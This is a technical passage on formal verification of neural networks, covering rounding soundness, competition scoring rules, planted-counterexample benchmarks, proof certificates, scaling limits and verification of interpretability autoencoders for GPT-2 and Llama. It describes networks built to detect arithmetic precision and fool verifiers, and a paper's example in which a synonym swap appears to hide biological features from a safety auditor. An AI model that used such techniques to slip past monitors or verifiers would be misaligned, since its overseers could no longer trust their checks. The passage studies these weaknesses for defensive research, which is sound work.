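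A verifier can keep its limits valid by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, it would round 16,777,215.6 down to 16,777,215 and end at about −0.7, which is loose but valid. The PyRAT team says its tool is sound in floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026, the year it switched to a GPU machine for the competition, it limited this claim to CPU computations. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors much smaller but does not remove them.

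### A deployed network that computes something else

Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors proves a statement about a network of real numbers, while the network in use rounds its results. Add two neurons to the running example that output 16,777,216 for every input, and let the last layer add one and subtract the other:

f = 2.5 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, f is still at least 0.5. But at the input (1, 0), a 32-bit program that works from left to right gets 0.5, rounds 16,777,216.5 to 16,777,216, and returns 0, which violates the property f > 0. The program also returns 0 at every other input where f should be at most 1. Together, these inputs make up 14% of the box. A program that subtracts the two large numbers from each other first, or uses 64 bits, correctly returns 0.5 at (1, 0).

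Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed program computes. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also prove that interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to guarantee theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness, so careful rounding doesn't solve the problem. They argue that practical soundness takes far more computation.

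These attacks require a network designed to deceive, so they matter most when the supplier has a reason to cheat whoever verifies it. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, and a user can allow for it by proving f > 0.001 instead of f > 0. This guarantees that the computed output is positive only if someone has also proved that the rounding error is at most 0.001.

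### Checking without a counterexample

The organisers of VNN-COMP can replay a counterexample to check it, but they can't check a claimed proof this way. They detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the tool that claimed the proof earns points for it.

ACT, a new entry in 2026, uses a test that needs no counterexample. According to its description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the results lie within the bounds it has computed, since a value outside them reveals a bug.

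Bounds tightened with an output constraint only have to hold at counterexamples, so this test would raise false alarms for them. Restricting the test to counterexamples doesn't work when the property is true, because there are none to sample.

### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues take a set of inputs and, for half of them, pick a random nearby input and a random wrong label. Each coordinate of the nearby input differs from the original by between rε and ε, where ε is the largest change the property allows and r is a fixed fraction. They then train a network to give the wrong label there but the right label everywhere else nearby.

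These goals conflict, which makes training difficult. For the planted inputs, the loss is

max(0, s − s′ + λ),

where s′ is the score of the wrong label at the planted input and s is the score of the correct label. The loss reaches 0 once s′ exceeds s by λ, so training doesn't push the wrong score any higher. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find. For the rest of the region, Zhou and colleagues attack the network in every round of training and teach it to resist the inputs they find. Training on the newest attacks alone often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones, so they also reuse attacks from the most recent rounds.

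They then run a stronger attack and discard every planted counterexample it finds, along with those the network failed to learn. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and Transformers. A verifier's own attack is unlikely to find them, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it produces for these instances is wrong. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every instance is unsafe.

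The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Several of its creators also work on α,β-CROWN, so they were reporting errors in their own tool. Passing the benchmark doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because a bug may affect only kinds of network that the benchmark doesn't include.

### Formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark builds its networks from logical formulas instead of training them, so the correct answers are known. Its creator, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. For inputs of 0 and 1, y₁ reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula. y₂ is positive if any input is not exactly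 0 or 1. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 instances. According to Kaulen and colleagues, SobolBox solved 10 and got 33 wrong. Half of the formulas have no solution, yet SobolBox had no correct proofs, so the 33 wrong answers were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. An input of 0.9999999 instead of 1 would be enough to invalidate a counterexample. SobolBox's developer has since added a search mode that rounds the inputs for such benchmarks.

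### One millionth in the 2025 competition

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances, all of which have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each one. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 instances and CORA for 18. The organisers accepted all 30 of these proofs as correct in the official ranking.

The cause was the official rule for checking counterexamples, which allowed no numerical tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding can make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware. Suppose a tool computes f as −0.0000003 at some input, while the organisers' machine computes 0.0000002. Under the rule, this counterexample couldn't refute another tool's claim of proof.

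As on CIFAR-100, two tools could therefore contradict each other and both earn points. The organisers accepted 647 counterexamples from α,β-CROWN and 795 proofs from SobolBox on the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 362 instances.

The table compares the official results with the organisers' second evaluation, which tolerates errors of up to one millionth.

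| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Benchmark behind the increase | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
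| nnenum | 0 | 0 | | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP | 593.3 | 529.0 |

All 433 additional wrong answers are claimed proofs. For each tool, the number of accepted proofs falls by as much as the number of wrong answers rises, and the number of counterexamples stays the same. NNV loses almost 100 points, enough to fall behind nnenum. SobolBox has 382 additional wrong answers but loses only 64 points, because its score on safeNLP can't fall below 0.

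The tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. In the running example, the property f > 0.4999995 is true because f is never below 0.5. But at (1, 0), f is only half a millionth above that threshold, so the second evaluation would accept (1, 0) as a counterexample.

Some of the 433 proofs may therefore be correct. The 30 on SoundnessBench are almost certainly false, since every instance there has a counterexample by design. SobolBox's 382 are probably false too, because its developer doesn't claim that its proofs are sound. PyRAT's two on MetaRoom are harder to judge. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a small movement may change some pixels so little that a tolerance of one millionth noticeably enlarges the input region.

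For benchmarks with known answers, the organisers could avoid this problem by checking each tool's results against those answers. Kaulen and colleagues planned to explore this, and Ladner and colleagues still listed it as a plan a year later.

### The rule since 2026

In 2026, the organisers replayed all counterexamples with fixed software versions and allowed no tolerance on the inputs. If the output misses the unsafe set by at most 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but doesn't count against tools that claim a proof. This protects correct proofs near the boundary, but it also protects false ones, as the official 2025 rule did. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise and note that results very close to the boundary can still depend on details of the arithmetic.

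The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT, which gave 5 wrong answers in 2025 and 94 in 2026. If the listing is correct, the increase came from new benchmarks, file formats or rules, not changes to the tool. A low error count in one year is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

### What a proof certificate contains

A verifier can also output its proof as a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. Omri Isac, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The certificate lists the constraints that a counterexample would have to satisfy and shows that they contradict each other.

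The certificate is a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. Each leaf stores one number for every equation, as *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results must give an equation that no values within the known bounds can satisfy. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

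In the running example, splitting the first neuron, and then the second where the first is active, gives three leaves. In the leaf where both neurons are active, the equations are

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0, x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0 and 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ − f = 0.

The certificate stores the numbers 1, 1 and −1. The weighted sum is

2x₁ + f − 2.5 = 0.

But x₁ is at most 1 and a counterexample has f ≤ 0, so the left side is at most −0.5. The checker needs only multiplication, addition and a comparison, which it can do with exact fractions. It also must confirm that the splits cover every case.

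Bounds that the verifier derives during the search need their own entries. For example, the first equation shows that z₁ ≤ 2, from which a ReLU rule derives max(0, z₁) ≤ 2. *PICID* (2025) calls z₁ ≤ 2 the causing bound and the result the derived bound. The proof may use a derived bound only at the node where the verifier found it and in the branches below it.

### What certificates cost

A verifier that solves a linear program in each leaf can construct the numbers while solving, so producing them takes little extra work. Storing and checking them can take a lot of memory and time, since the certificate grows with the search tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* notes that keeping all such proofs to polynomial size would show that NP = coNP, which is a major open problem.

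The early ACAS Xu runs give a rough idea of how large a certificate would be. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits for the first property, or about 37,000 per network, and the tree for one network would have about as many leaves. Each network computes 305 weighted sums, so with one number per sum in every leaf, the certificate would contain about 11 million numbers. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making certificates smaller.

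If rounding errors have corrupted a leaf, the check fails and the user gets a warning instead of a false proof. If the property is true and only the recorded proof is flawed, a different solver that also produces proofs can redo that leaf, and its proof replaces the flawed part of the tree.

The checker is also a program and can have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore uses Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and includes a proof of the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. Users then have to trust Imandra and a small checker instead of the whole verifier. They still have to check that the certificate describes the right network and property.

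Few verifiers produce certificates. The method by Isac and colleagues suits tools like Marabou, which split the problem and solve linear programs. The NeuralSAT team lists a paper on generating and checking proofs among its publications. The α,β-CROWN team doesn't mention certificates in the description of its 2026 entry, although its tool computes much of what a certificate would need. The tool's slopes and multipliers serve the same purpose as the numbers in a leaf, so a checker could use them to recompute each bound exactly, but it would also have to check all the intermediate bounds. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal.

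Checking a certificate can reveal coding and rounding errors in the verifier, but not a difference between the exact network and the deployed one. For the network with the two large constants, an exact checker would accept the proof that f is at least 0.5, even though the 32-bit program returns 0.

### Certificates under an output constraint

Bounds that hold only at counterexamples may seem hard to certify, but certificates already assume that the output is unsafe. In the leaf above, f ≤ 0 is one of the constraints that lead to the contradiction. A verifier could therefore record INVPROP's bounds as derived bounds. The entry for z₁ ≥ −0.5 in the running example would justify these steps:

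0 ≥ f ≥ 0.5 − x₁, so x₁ ≥ 0.5. Since x₂ ≥ −1, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ −0.5.

Adding a similar entry for z₂ tightens the relaxation enough to give f ≥ 0.1, which contradicts f ≤ 0. The certificate needs two derived bounds and one leaf, with no splits. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* uses a form of Farkas' lemma that allows weights of any sign on equations and non-negative weights on inequalities. INVPROP's multipliers γ fit this form because they are non-negative weights on the inequalities of the unsafe set.

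In a larger network, the tool would have to store separate slopes and multipliers for every bound it tightened. INVPROP works in rounds, so the certificate would also need the bounds from earlier rounds that later ones depend on. Each entry could rely only on bounds the checker had already accepted, since otherwise two bounds could justify each other. The certificate could end up smaller or larger than one without output constraints, depending on how many splits the tighter bounds avoided.

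If the unsafe set is a disjunction, the tree can begin with one branch for each case. A bound derived under f ≤ 0 is then used only in the branch for f ≤ 0, so it cannot affect the proof for another case.

Certificates would also expose a verifier that reuses such a bound for the wrong property. For example, a verifier might use x₁ ≥ 0.5 in a false proof that f is below 2, where the unsafe set is f ≥ 2. The entry for x₁ ≥ 0.5 depends on f ≤ 0, which is not among the new constraints, so the checker would reject the proof.

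## Where verification stops scaling

A certificate can record only a proof that a verifier has already found, and for many networks no verifier finds one in time. A network's size is a poor predictor of whether a verifier will succeed. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network in the competition, but it left more than a third of the instances undecided for two image classifiers with about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The table uses figures from Kaulen and colleagues.

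| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

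### What makes an instance hard

Some of the VGGNet16 properties let only one pixel of a photograph change, while others let every pixel change. With one pixel, the input region has at most three dimensions, one per color channel, and most neurons receive almost constant inputs and stay stable. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of property, so α,β-CROWN's score of 18 out of 18 doesn't show that it can handle large changes to a whole photograph.

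Even very large networks can be manageable if they have few inputs, because the verifier can split the input box. Halving the range of both inputs of a TLL network ten times gives only about a million boxes, whereas halving the range of every input of an image network even once gives too many to check. The number of inputs doesn't determine difficulty on its own, though. The TinyImageNet classifier has three times as many inputs as the CIFAR-100 ones, yet α,β-CROWN solved more of its instances.

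The size of the box matters at least as much. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) varied it while keeping the network fixed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that researchers attach to a language model to make its inner values readable. This one, made for GPT-2, tries to reproduce the 768 values it receives using only a few of its 24,576 hidden neurons at a time. Ladner and Althoff let every input vary by up to ε and certified a limit on the largest error in any output. The median limit was 11 for ε = 0.01, 320 for ε = 0.1 and about 51,000 for ε = 0.5. The limit thus rose 29-fold when the box was widened tenfold, and another 160-fold when it was widened a further fivefold.

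Some of that growth may be real error, but unstable neurons probably explain much of it. About 74 hidden neurons are active on an unperturbed input, while about 8,400 can be active across a box around paraphrases of the same sentence. ReluSplitter isolates the effect of unstable neurons better because it adds them without changing the function the network computes.

### The share still unproved

The percentage of instances solved includes counterexamples as well as proofs, so it can be high even when much remains to be proved. α,β-CROWN solved 153 of the 180 instances in the CORA benchmark (85%), but 131 of those answers were counterexamples. The last column of this table gives the percentage proved among the instances that the tool didn't refute.

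| Benchmark, 2025 | Instances | Counterexamples | Proofs | Proved share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 180 | 131 | 22 | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 29 | 100 | 58% |
| ViT | 200 | 0 | 125 | 63% |
| ReluSplitter | 220 | 20 | 151 | 76% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 38 | 137 | 85% |

Some undecided instances may have counterexamples that the tool missed, so even a perfect verifier might not reach 100%. For CIFAR-100, using the proposers' estimate of the number of counterexamples raises the share to 61%. The CORA team also set short time limits to reward fast tools.

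### Each level of splits doubles the work

β-CROWN needed roughly 18,000 subproblems per image on CNN-B-Adv, enough to fill a balanced search tree about 13 splits deep. If a proof needs 40 splits on every branch, the tree has about a trillion leaves. Each level doubles the number of leaves, so a computer a thousand times faster would get only ten levels deeper in the same time.

Real search trees are less regular because some branches end early and splitting one neuron can fix the states of many others. Tighter bounds help more than faster hardware because they end branches higher in the tree, and each level removed halves the remaining work.

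### Relaxation error grows with depth

Two ReLUs can pass on any number unchanged, because

max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x.

A network built from several such layers returns its input, so for x between −1 and 1, the most the output can exceed x is 0 at any depth. With one layer, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5, because at x = 0 it allows the first ReLU to output 0.5 and the second to output 0. The bound is 0.83 with two layers and 1.08 with three. As layers are added, it approaches 2, the largest possible difference between two numbers in this range.

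The intermediate bounds are exact at every layer, since each neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1. The error grows because each layer relaxes values that already contain the previous layer's error.

In this network, splitting the input at 0 and recomputing the inner bounds makes every neuron stable. In a trained network, neurons switch on and off at different inputs, so one split rarely stabilizes them all.

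### A ceiling for relaxing one neuron at a time

Drawing better lines around each ReLU can't remove this error, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph. So a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately can't get a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

In the running example the barrier is at −0.5, the bound that CROWN, α-CROWN and the linear program all returned.

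The argument for the barrier assumes that the relaxation is convex, that it treats neurons one at a time and that all methods use the same intermediate bounds. Cuts overcome the barrier by linking several neurons, and splits by replacing one convex region with two smaller ones. Output constraints tighten the intermediate bounds, but the computation INVPROP needs to tighten all of them grows quadratically with depth. The exact problem is still NP-complete, so none of these methods avoids the worst case.

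### Products and softmax in Transformers

The ViT classifiers are small, but they use attention, the operation that lets a Transformer combine information from different parts of its input. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. For a product pq, the McCormick lower bound can be too low by as much as

(uₚ − ℓₚ)(u_q − ℓ_q),

so doubling both ranges quadruples the largest error. For an unstable ReLU, doubling the range only doubles it.

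Softmax then turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

If both scores range from −1 to 1, this weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and the denominator separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) gives the exact range, but a verifier that then bounds the two weights separately still allows both to be 0.88 at once, even though they must sum to 1.

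The α,β-CROWN team simplified its two ViTs so that they could be verified at all. The models have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training.

### Memory

Verifiers can also run out of memory. A zonotope stores one vector for every input that varies and usually another for every neuron the verifier relaxes. One of the sparse autoencoders that Ladner and Althoff verified belongs to the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The autoencoder has 2,048 inputs and 131,072 hidden neurons, so a full zonotope for the hidden layer could contain over 17 billion numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, these take up about 70 gigabytes, while the graphics card in the laptop Ladner and Althoff used had 16 gigabytes of memory.

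They avoided storing this zonotope because the autoencoder has only one hidden layer. If the input region is a box, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for that layer, so the program can compute every relaxation line in advance. It can then multiply the weights on both sides of the layer into a single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which cuts memory use by a factor of 64. The shortcut doesn't carry over directly to networks with several nonlinear layers.

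### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Suppose that training multiplies the output weights of both neurons in the running example by 0.8:

f = 2.5 − 0.8 max(0, z₁) − 0.8 max(0, z₂).

CROWN's lower bound rises from −0.5 to 0.1, which proves the property without a split. But the function has also changed. At (1, 0), f has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so the network has become less accurate if 0.5 was the right answer.

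Certified training makes this trade-off automatically by including computed bounds in the training loss. The version that Ladner and Althoff used, set-based training, minimises

(1 − τ) · (error on the original input) + τ · (size of the computed output set),

with τ = 0.1 by default. They retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder separately for each box size. The table gives the median certified limit on its error.

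| Allowed change ε | Original | Retrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 | +177% |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 | −41% |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 | −70% |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 | −65% |

Retraining improved the guarantee only for larger boxes. For the smallest box, it made the guarantee almost three times worse, probably because the autoencoder had lost accuracy and there was little relaxation error to remove.

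A network's certified limit can also improve while its accuracy gets much worse. Ladner and Althoff tried retraining with LoRA, which adjusts the weights only through small added matrices. Increasing the rank of these matrices from 16 to 32 cut the median limit from 136 to 61 but raised the mean squared error on unperturbed inputs from 123 to 766. Retraining all the weights gave a limit of 50 and an error of 16.

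The ViT classifiers, which the α,β-CROWN team trained mainly on adversarial examples, classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their small size probably explains part of the low accuracy. The CORA benchmark could in principle isolate the effect of training, because it applies three training methods to one architecture, but the published results combine all three.

### Certificates for small language models

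Replacing words in a sentence creates too many combinations to test one by one. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. A verifier can cover all the combinations at once by drawing a box around each word's embedding that is large enough to include the embeddings of its alternatives.

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, applied this idea to fairness. They first trained the embeddings so that gendered words such as "man" and "woman" ended up close together. They then rewrote records from the 1994 US census as sentences and trained Transformers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each of 50 sentences, they searched for the largest change to the embeddings for which they could still prove that the prediction stays the same. They counted a sentence as certified if that change was at least 0.0003,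 the largest distance they measured between related gender words. A separate model classified online comments as toxic or not, and its certificate covered substitutions of toxic words.

| Model | Accuracy | Sentences certified |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 8 Transformer blocks | 88% | 90% |
| Income, 10 Transformer blocks | 88% | 12% |
| Toxicity, 3 Transformer blocks | 95% | 50% |

Adding two blocks reduced the certified share from 90% to 12% without changing the accuracy. The drop is consistent with relaxation error growing with depth, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause. The verifier is incomplete, and Chen and colleagues count a sentence as uncertified whether the model is unfair on it or the verifier just failed to prove it fair. It's also unclear how well the results carry over to new sentences, since the paper describes the 50 sentences as held-out test data in one place and as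 a sample from the training set in another.

Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a language model from 2018, because verifying it was intractable. They say that Shi and others could verify Transformers in 2020 when at most two words in a sentence changed, and that Bonaert and others extended this in 2021 to longer sentences in which every word changes.

### Parts of larger language models

Ladner and Althoff scaled to larger models by verifying one layer at a time and choosing an easier property. Their property concerns the networks that researchers use to interpret a model, rather than the model's answers. Such a network is either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which imitates one of the model's layers. If it behaves differently from the original, its readable features describe something the model doesn't compute.

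For each of 200 test sentences, they paraphrased the words before a chosen word, ran the model on every version and drew a box around the resulting inner values. They then certified a limit on the difference between the stand-in and the original inside this box. The median time was 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. On GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, the certified limit for the autoencoder was typically below 1 in layer 1 but much larger in later layers. The largest differences an attack could find also rose, so loose bounds don't explain the increase.

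The table compares three degrees of paraphrase for the Llama autoencoder, which keeps only its 32 strongest features. The values are medians for layer 1, and "undecided" means the verifier couldn't determine whether a feature would be among the 32.

| Paraphrase | Undecided features, of 131,072 | Largest error found | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
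| Sentence rewritten by a language model | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The ratio of the certified limit to the largest error found rises from about four in the first row to about ten in the last. With a rewritten sentence, nearly every feature is undecided, so the verifier must allow for almost any combination of them.

These results don't prove anything about the whole model, because the box for each layer encloses values that Ladner and Althoff observed by running the model rather than everything the previous layer could produce. They propose proving for every block that its possible outputs fit inside the box assumed for the next one. The outputs don't currently fit, and Ladner and Althoff put the shortfall at a factor of five for the autoencoder in layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging the boxes would loosen the bounds on the later blocks, so they suggest retraining the model until the outputs fit.

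GPT-2 may also lack the robustness that verification would aim to prove. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

### Guarantees about probabilities

Accepting some chance of failure makes some problems easier, depending on where the uncertainty lies. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) calls an algorithm sound if it proves with certainty that the probability of some output lies within given limits, and "probably sound" if those limits are correct only with a chosen probability.

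Their own algorithm is sound. Like an ordinary verifier, it splits the input region and bounds the network on each piece, then adds up the probabilities of the pieces it has decided. In the running example, with every input in the box equally likely, the earlier CROWN bounds put the probability of f ≤ 1 between 12.5% and 75%. Splitting the range of x₁ in half lowers the upper bound to 50%, because f is above 1 on the half with x₁ ≤ 0. Further splits narrow the bounds towards the true probability of 14%.

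On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, this took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and Boetius and colleagues note that the problem is #P-hard, like computing an exact preimage.

Sampling scales much further. If about 6.9 million random inputs produce no failure, the calculation RF-ProVe uses for its boxes gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than one in a million inputs are unsafe. The required number of samples is the same for a network with 13,000 parameters as for one with 138 million, and it doesn't depend on the input dimension either. As with RF-ProVe, though, the result doesn't protect against an attacker. An attack that works only if 100 particular pixels are all brighter than in the original image would turn up about once in 10³⁰ random samples, but an attacker who follows gradients might find it in seconds.

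In the 2025 object detection benchmark, NNV reported 71 of 72 instances as proved, ten more than α,β-CROWN. But NNV has a probabilistic mode for large networks, and the results don't show which of its methods produced these answers, so some of the 71 may not be proofs.

For some properties, the user wants to know a probability. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, compares a network's approval rates for two groups and often requires their ratio to be at least 0.8. No single input can violate this, so an ordinary verifier can't check it. Chen and colleagues certify a different kind of fairness, in which changing the gender words in one person's record doesn't change the prediction.

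### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Proponents of "guaranteed safe" AI want developers to prove that an advanced system is safe before they use it. Their designs combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Critics reply that the specification is missing, and that more computing power won't produce it.

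The best argument for proofs is that testing can't rule out the failures that matter most, which are the ones an adversary is looking for. Ladner and Althoff make this case for safety auditors who read a model's features to decide whether to block a request. A proof gives an upper bound on how much the features can change, while an attack gives only a lower bound. They also argue that verification doesn't have to scale to today's models as they are, because developers can design and retrain a model block by block until the proofs succeed.

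The safeNLP benchmark supports the critics. Its networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, which a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then classifies. The input region is the smallest box around the embeddings of a sentence and its generated paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, so computing power is not the obstacle. But a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof doesn't cover paraphrases whose embeddings lie outside the box.

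The main example in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* has the same weakness. The example is a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, and the illustration suggests that swapping one synonym hides the biological features from the auditor. According to the appendix, the features disappeared at a point that an attack found inside the box around the paraphrases. The paper doesn't show that any actual sentence produces that point.

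Writing the specification in words doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues took their toxic terms from a public list, and their printed examples include the word "gay". They acknowledge that such lists need expert knowledge and regular updates. A certificate built on that list could correctly prove that a filter treats "gay" like an insult. The mistaken ACAS Xu property was a similar error in a system with only five inputs, and engineers noticed it because they could see from the counterexamples that the behaviour was acceptable. There is no agreed way to translate a rule like "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" into boxes and inequalities.

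This objection is strongest against promises that a system is safe in general. It is weaker against narrow properties, such as limits on a controller's outputs, which engineers can state precisely and verifiers already prove for small networks. For language models, even a precise property can currently be checked only in small cases. For example, a program can check whether the next word stays the same when any one word in a given sentence is replaced by a synonym, because it can try every synonym. But when many words can change at once, there are too many combinations to try, and verifiers can't yet propagate useful bounds through all of GPT-2.
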